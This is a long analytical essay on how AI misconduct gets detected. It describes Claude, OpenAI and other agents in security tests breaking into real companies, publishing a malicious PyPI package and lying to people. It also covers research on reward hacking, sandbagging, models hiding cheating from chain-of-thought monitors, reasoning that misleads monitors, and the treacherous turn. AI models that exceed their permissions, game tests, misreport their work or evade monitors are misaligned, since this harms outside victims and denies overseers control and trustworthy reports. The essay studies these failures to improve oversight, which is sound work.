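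It is less clear whether the agent knew it was deceiving real people. According to SC Media, its reasoning suggested at some points that it recognised it was acting in the real world and at others that it thought it was still in the exercise. AISI had also given some agents the wrong instructions, which led them to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits. Tris Simondsen, a reader commenting on Schneier's post, argued that such agents aren't "going rogue" but are optimising for a goal in a badly specified environment.

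On 23 October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which it describes as examining why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. In its August incident report, AISI had suggested that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. The wrong instructions can't be the whole explanation, though, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

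The behaviour isn't confined to Anthropic's models. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Simondsen's objection does limit what we can learn about detection from the two incidents. An agent that is only trying to finish a task has no particular reason to hide from the people who assigned it. The Mythos 5 agent lied to Demir and the maintainer because they were in the way of its goal, and AISI's account contains no sign that it tried to deceive AISI. An AI that saw its overseers as the obstacle might put the same effort into deceiving them. It would also know from the published reports that Tor traffic and overloaded services attract attention.

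AISI has begun to audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time, much as Anthropic has searched its own stored transcripts.

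## The AI break-ins that Anthropic found only by searching old records

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar behaviour. By the next day it had found three break-ins at real organisations that nobody at Anthropic had known about. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Six of these runs contained break-ins, the earliest in April.

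All six took place in test environments that belonged to Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests. In each, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet.

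In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which dated from January and had also happened in one of Irregular's tests.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outsider's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target; in the worst run, downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company's server stopped responding |
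| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems | It decided that the company was real and stopped |

Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. No run in the table ended because someone at Anthropic or Irregular stepped in.

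### Who could have noticed

The victims were in the best position to notice the break-ins, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected nothing. Nolan (2026) reports the same of all three organisations in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, and Anthropic does too in one line of its own post. Anthropic could hardly have known this about the third organisation, which it was still trying to reach.

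At least one victim had visible traces of intrusion in its systems. While attacking the company with the similar name, Opus 4.7 found user accounts that earlier intruders had left, with names such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF usually stands for "capture the flag"). Anthropic suspects that other AI instances created the accounts, but doesn't say whether those instances came from its own runs.

The Mythos 5 attack did set off an alarm. The model had read in the fictional company's documents that employees regularly installed a software package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, so it tried many email providers, searched for a phone number to register with, and looked for money to pay for one. It published the package after about 1,400 actions.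 PyPI's security systems removed it in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the model.

PyPI responded very quickly compared with the earlier cases. But it had detected only a malicious package from an account with a disposable email address, and had no obvious reason to suspect that it came from an AI developer's test. Removing the package protected later users, but it didn't alert Anthropic or stop the agent, which was preparing another malicious package when its session ended. Hugging Face similarly detected an attack by AI agents but couldn't tell who was running them.

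Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher whom Nolan quotes, welcomed the search and the quick disclosure but was concerned by the apparent lack of real-time monitoring.

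Anthropic hasn't published the size of the sample. A random sample of 1% of all runs would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven runs with break-ins, and a 10% sample would have had a 52% chance. If the sample had included one, a reviewer would still have had to recognise what had happened.

### The transcripts the first search missed

Anthropic relied on AI agents for the first search because it had many transcripts to cover and wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agents missed a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, which was due to investigate the incidents independently. That set contained the fourth break-in, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

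Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a later, much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

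The two searches allow a small capture-recapture estimate, like those economists have made for cartels. The first search found three incidents, and the wide search found those three plus one more, so the first found 75% of the incidents that the second did. Dividing three by 75% gives an estimated total of four, which would mean that the two searches together missed none.

This estimate assumes that the searches were independent and that every incident was equally easy to find, and neither assumption is safe. Both searches looked for internet access and used Claude to do much of the reading, and staff already knew what the four incidents looked like when the second search began. Both would probably miss a break-in of a kind that Claude tends to misread. They would also miss misconduct that didn't involve internet access, such as an agent deliberately writing faulty code for Anthropic's own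 use.

The result also doesn't rule out milder cases. In August, Anthropic reported that models had exploited misconfigurations in its internal test environments without compromising any outside system. Still, the wide search is good evidence that there weren't dozens more attacks as blatant as these four.

### How far the Andersen comparison goes

OpenAI's announcement led to unusually close scrutiny of Anthropic's records, much as Arthur Andersen's collapse had led to close scrutiny of its clients' accounts. The announcement can't have affected how the models behaved, because the runs had already taken place.

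Unlike the Andersen study, Anthropic's search had no comparison group under ordinary scrutiny. But Anthropic does know that before the search, self-exposure and routine monitoring had revealed none of the four incidents, a detection rate of zero out of four.

Four cases are too few to establish that ordinary scrutiny almost never reveals such incidents. If it had a 50% chance of revealing each one, independently, it would miss all four about 6% of the time. With a 30% chance, that figure would be about 24%. All four incidents were also less than seven months old when the search began, and some might have come out later without it.

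The chances to catch the incidents weren't independent, either. All four incidents happened in one partner's misconfigured environments, in a part of Anthropic's testing that it barely monitored. One proper check of those environments would probably have exposed the problem behind all of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as a single problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. This fairly describes how the incidents escaped notice, though it is too generous to the models, which behaved badly in several different ways. The four incidents therefore count as little more than one observation for estimating a detection rate.

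The searches also don't show how often the models misbehave. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate depends heavily on how many of the runs had a working route to the internet and a task that gave the model a reason to use it. Anthropic hasn't published that number. When Anthropic later simulated misconfigured exercises whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

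These percentages are probably too high for ordinary conditions, because the software running the simulations was trying to provoke misconduct. In every harmful run, the model also correctly believed that the situation was fake in some way. Even if the ordinary rates are much lower, the results suggest that break-ins were rare in the records mainly because models rarely had the opportunity.

### Evidence that nobody read

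Anthropic found that Claude did not try to conceal evidence of its actions in any of the four incidents. This must refer to the records that Anthropic keeps, since a malicious package is useful only if the people who install it don't know what it contains. The models were very open in those records. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up on the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running. Those attempts were a very clear sign of trouble, and they sat in a stored transcript from January to August.

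Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that current AI systems are relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, and that the evidence they leave has made them much easier to catch. He links to a case at OpenAI in which monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Agents left plenty of evidence at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic took months to find its incidents because nothing was checking that evidence.

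None of the four incidents belongs in the narrow count of self-exposure. They belong in the broad count only if leaving an accurate transcript is a mistake. The wide search began with network addresses, which any accurate record of an attack over the internet will contain, however careful the attacker is. The agent could have avoided leaving them only by tampering with the record, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do. The addresses are therefore more like the phone records in the murder of the drug dealer than a dropped wallet, and it seems better to leave the incidents out of the broad count too.

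Mythos 5 showed one small sign of being less than fully open. Anthropic's researchers paused its transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when they presented the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect. The difference would matter more if other models showed it too, because overseers who question an AI about its conduct can rarely promise that nobody will read the answers.

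### Whether the models thought it was a simulation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written that the systems they were attacking were part of the exercise, and Anthropic believed them. It withdrew that judgement six weeks later. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and it regrets making such strong claims about their beliefs based on what they wrote.

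The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers showed the outputs from its run, one at a time and without context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the evidence as real at only 1% of its steps. It could recognise the real internet but seldom did so while it had a task to finish.

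The researchers also edited the transcript and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI attack. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model noted this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

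Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. Each time researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded that nobody had. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated but treated almost everything it found as part of the exercise.

The most encouraging detail in the July report was that the internal research model stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. When researchers later replayed the run from that moment, allowing up to ten further actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of such runs would end within about 120 actions. Anthropic points out that the model might continue indefinitely if its decisions are strongly correlated. In either case, its good behaviour in the original run was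 probably lucky, which researchers could not have learned from one transcript.

Anthropic's change of mind affects how much we can learn from the lack of concealment. A model that sincerely believes it is in an exercise has no reason to hide its actions. If Mythos 5 half knew that it was doing real damage and still left a full record, its openness is slightly more reassuring than it seemed in July. But like the agents in the OpenAI and AISI incidents, it had little reason to hide from the people who had set its task, and Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents.

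The change also shows that investigators can find a transcript without understanding it. Anthropic's staff had the Mythos 5 transcript in July and accepted the model's own explanation. In later tests, one of the company's automated monitors accepted the same explanation.

Almost all of this is Anthropic's account of its own models. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check that incident. METR's investigation should provide a check on the others. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that METR has wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and Anthropic has agreed to let its employees share confidential information. But METR's *Updates* page, with entries up to 5 November, lists no findings on the four incidents, and in early December METR's front page still featured only its work on the OpenAI case. METR's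 October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate from the investigation and much more limited, because it relied entirely on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August.

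## Whether AI models keep revealing misconduct in their written reasoning

Human offenders rarely write down what they are doing while they do it. Confessions exposed only about 1% of the workplace frauds in ACFE's survey. AI models often write something close to a confession before they act, as when Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack.

An admission in a model's chain of thought exposes misconduct only if a person or a program reads it. It therefore belongs in the broad count of self-exposure if the reader would otherwise have missed the misconduct, but it will almost never belong in the narrow count. How long overseers can rely on such admissions depends on why models make them.

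### Why models write their plans down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models might keep revealing misconduct in their written reasoning. The first is that on hard enough tasks, a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only up the stack, so if a calculation needs more sequential steps than there are layers, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the bottom.

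The second reason is habit. Models learned language from human writing and tend to think aloud in it even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues quote models writing "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Developers have also usually had no reason to discourage such remarks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the software scores only the final answer, an admission in the reasoning does not lower the score.

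The need to write reasoning down is the more dependable reason to expect models to reveal misconduct, but it applies in fewer cases. A model planning a long cyberattack probably has to write down much of the plan, but one changing a single number in a spreadsheet may not have to write anything. Korbak and colleagues concede that even on a hard task, the text might contain only the innocent part of the reasoning.

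### OpenAI's study of cheating on coding tasks

The best-known test of these admissions is OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). It followed a reasoning model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in which the model's code had to pass a set of tests. The model found two general ways to pass without solving the tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward in a way its developers didn't intend.

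The researchers used GPT-4o, a weaker model, as a monitor. It caught 60% of these hacks when it could see only the stronger model's actions and output, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. If the hacks it caught with the reasoning included all those it caught without it, about 37% of its catches (35 out of 95) depended on the written reasoning.

OpenAI then tried to stop the cheating by lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. After a little of this training, the model cheated less and solved more tasks properly. After more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped writing down that it intended to, so the monitor missed most of the cheating.

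### Google's accidental version

OpenAI had applied its penalty deliberately, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related words appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

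These figures measure different things, but they can be combined. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the number mentioned fell by only about 10%. Hacking-related words fell much more, which would mean that the remaining admissions had become shorter or vaguer. Anyone who tracked shortcuts by searching for those words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when the total had risen by a quarter.

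In a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one pair of small runs. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Other developers have made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such incident. That figure doesn't measure how much the exposure changed the model. A software error can expose the reasoning to training even when a developer's policy is to leave it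 alone.

### How a penalty removes the admission

A simplified example shows why the penalty helps at first and later backfires. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 point if its reasoning admits to cheating. Cheating always passes the tests, while honest work passes 40% of the time. At the start, the model works honestly in half of its attempts, and in most of the others it cheats and admits it.

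| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Average reward | Compared with the overall average (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50% | 0.4 | +0.15 |
| Cheating, with an admission | 45% | 0 | −0.25 |
| Cheating, without an admission | 5% | 1 | +0.75 |

Training makes behaviour with above-average rewards more common and behaviour with below-average rewards rarer. Open cheating therefore declines, while honest work and silent cheating both grow. If each kind of attempt changes in proportion to its share multiplied by how far its reward is from the average, honest work at first gains twice as much as silent cheating (0.5 × 0.15 against 0.05 × 0.75) because it is so much more common. A developer who checked the results at this stage would see a real increase in honest work.

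But silent cheating gets the highest reward per attempt, so it keeps growing. By the time open cheating has disappeared and silent cheating makes up a fifth of attempts, the average reward is 0.52. Honest work gets only 0.4, which is now below average, so it begins to decline too.

A model can learn to stop admitting to cheating in its written reasoning without ever deciding to hide it, because some of its attempts happen to leave out the admission and training reinforces those attempts. The outcome depends on whether honest work is rewarded as much as unadmitted cheating, so better tests that catch cheating in the code itself would help more than stricter checks of the reasoning.

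Penalties can also work indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers use a model's admissions to find and fix the tasks where it cheats, the cheating that survives across successive training runs may be the kind that models don't mention. The developers would be selecting for unmentioned cheating without penalizing any model's reasoning, much as police who catch only careless burglars leave the careful ones at large.

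### Reasoning that misleads the monitor

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. After the incidents in its hacking tests, Anthropic checked whether its automated monitors would have caught them. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation and concluded that the actions were allowed. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

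The run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so flagging even 1% of them might mean about 19 flags. But Anthropic judged that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. A few flags aren't much use if ordinary hacking exercises also produce some.

In the internal research model's run, by contrast, the reasoning helped the monitor. The monitor flagged nothing in the instructions, actions or results, and would probably have missed the break-in if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. Without the reasoning, the monitor would have caught the other case but probably missed this one. Running it twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would probably have caught both but raised more false alarms.

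Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, so the model may not have meant to deceive. The reasoning still had the same effect on the monitor as deliberate deception would. In OpenAI's coding study, the model's reasoning described what it was doing, and a weaker model could understand it. Mythos 5's reasoning also argued that its actions were acceptable, and a monitor has to judge whether such an argument is right as well as understand it. A monitor that accepts the argument without checking it makes the same mistake as Madoff's examiners, who took his word for his trades.

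Anthropic's other safeguards did better. A classifier that judges each action before it happens would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic says its new monitors for blocking escapes from test environments reliably catch this behaviour, but it built them after the incidents.

### Tests with planted flaws

Nobody knows how many real cases of misconduct these monitors miss, but researchers who plant a flaw in a model know how many there are to find, just as Wald knew how many planes had set out.

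In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the software that scores models' answers. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, did not. This suggests that the model's replies didn't reveal enough to identify the objective, although a single team is very little evidence.

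Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI investigators, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Four independent investigations would have had a 43% chance of at least one success, by the formula for repeated acts. So probably either the investigators were failing in similar ways, or a correct answer got lost when the findings were pooled.

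Hidden ability has been harder to find than a hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at AISI prepared five models, some of which it had trained to perform worse than they could. A second team could not reliably tell these models from the normal ones. A model that imitates a weaker model well enough does not reveal that it is underperforming, because its wrong answers look like the limits of its ability.

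These tests can make detection look easier than it would be in practice, because the investigators knew there might be something to find and an ordinary developer may not suspect anything. They can also make it look harder, because a deliberately planted flaw may be narrower and better hidden than an accidental one, which might affect a model's behaviour in many places. The results cover too few different flaws to average into a general detection rate.

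### Whether unpenalised reasoning stays informative

If penalties teach models to stop mentioning misconduct in their reasoning, developers could leave the reasoning unpenalised and keep reading it. Several results support this approach. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) gave several leading models high scores on whether a person could follow their reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The test measured how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues caution that it can't replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor.

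Training a model to reason more briefly, which saves money, seems to make its reasoning only modestly less revealing. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way, and the median length of its reasoning on one set of science questions fell by 70%. Its score on a similar measure fell only from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

Recent models' written reasoning also still reveals rule-breaking. Anthropic searched its training records for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. The search flagged about 2.5% of late training episodes for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 2.7% for Claude Opus 5, about the same as early in training. In one episode from Mythos 5's training, the model reasoned that restarting a program was technically a violation but that the grading depended only on the final file. These rates are hard to interpret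 because the search could find only what the models had put into words, so a model that broke rules just as often but mentioned it half as often would have a flagged rate half as high.

#### Evidence that silence can develop without a penalty

The strongest evidence against the reply comes from Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They never penalised the reasoning, and only the reward for the final answer was wrong. They trained three open models on three tasks, each time making one copy with the correct reward and one with a flawed reward:

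| Task | What the instructions asked for | What the flawed reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging two answers that people had rated equal | Score them fairly | Preferring the answer from a Gemini model |
| Programming | Pass every test | Passing some tests but failing at least one |

The copies trained with the flawed reward did what it favoured in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read the reasoning caught only 18% of these hacks. In the writing task, some answers were three times the allowed length, even though the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit.

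The monitor's job was unusually hard because it saw the task and the reasoning but not the answer. Anyone who could see the answers would have caught every overlong reply by counting the words. The hacks in the writing and judging tasks also needed hardly any planning, so the argument from necessity gives no reason to expect the models to write them down. The flawed rewards contradicted the instructions every time, whereas a real developer's scoring software would probably be wrong only some of the time. The study is strong evidence that a model's written reasoning can fail to match its behaviour even when training does not penalise the reasoning, but weaker evidence that this would happen in a long cyberattack.

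The monitor's performance also depended on chance. On the programming task, Yan and Hewitt trained each model three times from different random starting points, and for the two OpenAI models, the monitor's performance varied enormously between runs. A developer who found the reasoning informative in one run could not assume it would be informative in the next.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reasoning often becomes more informative early in ordinary reinforcement learning, then frequently stops improving or gets worse. It also found that reasoning was consistently less informative on harder tasks. This appears to conflict with the argument from necessity, which predicts that models must write down more of their thinking as tasks get harder. Both could be true if models write more on harder tasks but leave out a larger share of what matters.

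Anwar and colleagues collected published cases in which a model's behaviour didn't match its written reasoning. After training meant to reduce scheming, a version of OpenAI's o3 worked out ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted only five, two of which it had changed to wrong ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol lacked the tools for a coding task, in its reasoning it often considered explaining this, but it could then present unverified work as finished. The older GPT-5.5 more often wrote that it would proceed as though it had made the changes, which would have warned a monitor. These are only the cases people noticed, so we can't use them to estimate how common such mismatches are.

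Models may also be able to choose what their reasoning shows. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of how well models can control their written reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't yet exist. Habit is the weaker of the two reasons models think aloud, and a model with this control could break the habit if it had a motive to keep quiet. The ability alone isn't evidence that a model uses it to hide anything.

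#### Training models to be more open

Two of the 2026 studies also tried to make models' reasoning reveal misconduct again. Yan and Hewitt had another model look at attempts with high and low rewards and guess what the reward favoured, then added this guess to the instructions during training. Models trained this way began to write things such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Scores for how well a monitor could use the reasoning rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. The developer doesn't need to know about the flaw in the reward in advance, but the method depends on the guess being right.

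Anwar and colleagues started with a harder case, a small model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor. The model cheated in 86.3% of attempts. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheats and 2.9% of the other attempts, so a flag was, if anything, slight evidence that the model hadn't cheated.

They then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its own answer easier to predict. For each task, the model made several attempts, and each attempt earned

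(1/L) × [log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log (average P(answer | reasoning) over all the attempts)]

where L is the length of the answer. The reward is high when an answer is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts. It is close to zero when the reasoning makes no difference to the answer. Because no monitor takes part, the model gets no information about how to evade one. A second term in the training limits how far the model can change which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, which makes it costly to develop a private code.

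Afterwards the model cheated in 26.6% of attempts, and the monitor caught 37.4% of those cheats, with a false alarm rate of 3.9%. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less rather than because it confessed more. When Anwar and colleagues gave the new reasoning to the original model, it wrote correct code 47.6% of the time, compared with 12% when it used its own reasoning. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats, and this was in a small model whose cheating the researchers had planted and knew how to measure.

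## What the human and AI cases share, and an estimate for AI

Few of the discoveries that anyone has been able to count came from wrongdoers' errors alone. The table gives the narrow and broad counts of self-exposure for each group of cases, and the main reason to distrust the figures.

| Population | Narrow count | Broad count | Detection rate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,402 workplace frauds | 5% | 5% to 48%, plus an unknown share of audits | Unknown | Covers only frauds that an examiner traced to a culprit |
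| Large US companies; cartels | Not recorded | Not recorded | About a third of accounting frauds; under a fifth of price-fixing companies a year | Assumes that extra scrutiny finds every fraud, and that uncaught cartels resemble caught ones |
| Recorded crime; 200 serial killers | 2% to 4.5% of the killers (21% with arrests for other offences) | At least 28% of the killers | About 5% of property crimes and 28.5% of violent crimes | Easy cases dominate the solved ones |
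| Psychopathic, intelligent and careful offenders | Not recorded | Not recorded | 49% of young London offenders convicted by 26 | Relies on offenders' own reports |
| Spies and hackers | A few cases, including XZ Utils | Unknown, but includes Ames, Hanssen and Ulbricht | Roughly half of the Americans in the Venona cables | Leaves out spies and backdoors that nobody has found |
| OpenAI and AISI incidents | Neither, though an outage exposed part of OpenAI's | Both | Unknown | Covers only incidents that came to light |
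| Four Anthropic incidents | None | None | None before the search | One misconfiguration lay behind all four |
| Experiments on written reasoning | Does not apply | About 37% of a monitor's catches in one study | 95% of cheats by one model, 1.4% by a model trained to evade the monitor | Mostly simple cheating on short tasks |

Errors that helped somebody who was already looking were much more common than errors that were enough to expose a wrongdoer by themselves. Wherever researchers could independently estimate the total number of wrongdoers, a large share had not been caught.

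Many of the errors were also visible long before anyone noticed and pursued them. Ames bought his house with cash five years before his arrest, and the transcript in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up went unread from January to August.

The clearest exceptions are the XZ backdoor and the outage at OpenAI. Slow logins in the first case and a failed service in the second disrupted someone's work, which gave that person a reason to investigate before they suspected anything. A customer whose payment goes missing has a similar reason. An incriminating sentence in a stored transcript disrupts nobody's work, so it can go unnoticed indefinitely.

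Murder is a different kind of exception. Police clear about two-thirds of cases, but this is partly because they put a lot of effort into them and because victims often knew their killer, so the clearance rate doesn't show that murderers are careless.

### Differences that make exposure more likely

An AI can act far more often than a person. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in six days. A habit that causes a visible error once in 10,000 acts would probably never expose an accounts clerk, but it would produce about seven errors in that many messages and files.

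Developers can also re-examine a model's past conduct with better tools. Anthropic's wide search covered training environments, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of subagents (copies to which a model hands part of its work). Stored transcripts give an overseer a second chance to notice each error, whereas a detective investigating an old burglary depends on somebody having kept the evidence. However, an organisation that runs a model on its own machines may not keep any transcripts.

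Investigators can rerun an AI model from a chosen point in a transcript, which they can't do with a human suspect, but this helps only after someone has found a moment worth rerunning. Anthropic did this with its own models. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Signs that the internet was real had made no such difference to Claude Mythos 5. The models' internal activity also weakly suggested that Mythos 5 was less confident than some of its statements implied.

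Finally, what investigators learn about one copy of a model applies to every copy, and often to related models. After the break-ins, Anthropic built tests for the behaviour and found that two newer models also showed it, at lower rates.

Anthropic had been less successful at using milder examples to predict the serious ones. Before it found the break-ins, it had reported that Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a simulated business after earlier calling the practice unethical, and that Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials through low-level access to a system. Its pre-release tests still gave no warning of anything as severe as the attack through PyPI. None of those tests had combined a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the environment was real.

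### Differences that make exposure less likely

Living beyond one's means was the most common warning sign among workplace fraudsters, and it helped investigators identify Ames. An AI has no salary to outspend and no colleagues who know what it earns. It may still need money or accounts. Mythos 5, for example, looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, but only people reading its transcript or running the services it tried could have noticed.

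The loss of informants probably matters more. Tips exposed 43% of workplace frauds, and sources inside foreign intelligence services led to about half the arrests of American spies with security clearances. None of the signals OpenAI described came from an agent reporting the others.

*Scheming AIs* suggests that AIs caring only about their score on the current task could replace human informants, because they would report other AIs' plans if doing so raised their score. A developer would have to offer this reward before knowing whether there was anything to report, and avoid rewarding false accusations. Outsiders can also report misconduct that reaches them, as Hugging Face and the student Sinan Can Demir did, but not an AI that quietly writes faulty code for its own developer.

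Copies of one model may all use the same method, and if that method has no flaw, running more copies hardly raises the chance of being caught. Different models could also pursue the same goal. Carlsmith thinks successive models will probably have goals more similar to one another's than to those of any given group of people. If so, a newer model might continue an older one's plan without much coordination.

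Training can remove visible errors from every copy of a model at once. In the experiments at OpenAI and Google, penalties made models' reasoning less open about cheating while much of the cheating continued. *Scheming AIs* likewise warns that when developers correct misconduct found in a test, the model may learn to misbehave only when it expects not to be caught. Human offenders also learn from being caught, but one arrest doesn't teach every other offender to avoid the same mistake.

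Some harms also need only one success, and then the large number of acts no longer helps the overseer.

An AI is probably harder to catch by accident than a human offender, because it has no private life or human accomplices, and many accidental discoveries of wrongdoing come through these. Stored records and reruns probably make an AI easier to catch than a human, but mainly for people who are already searching.

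### The treacherous turn and the early warning

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes the treacherous turn, in which an AI "behaves cooperatively (increasingly so, as it gets smarter)" while it is weak, then strikes "without warning or provocation" when it becomes strong enough.

In his scenario, driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter, and people conclude that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a much more capable AI in isolation. Its behaviour improves with its intelligence, so they release it. The accident rate really had fallen, but among machines that had no reason to pretend to be safe.

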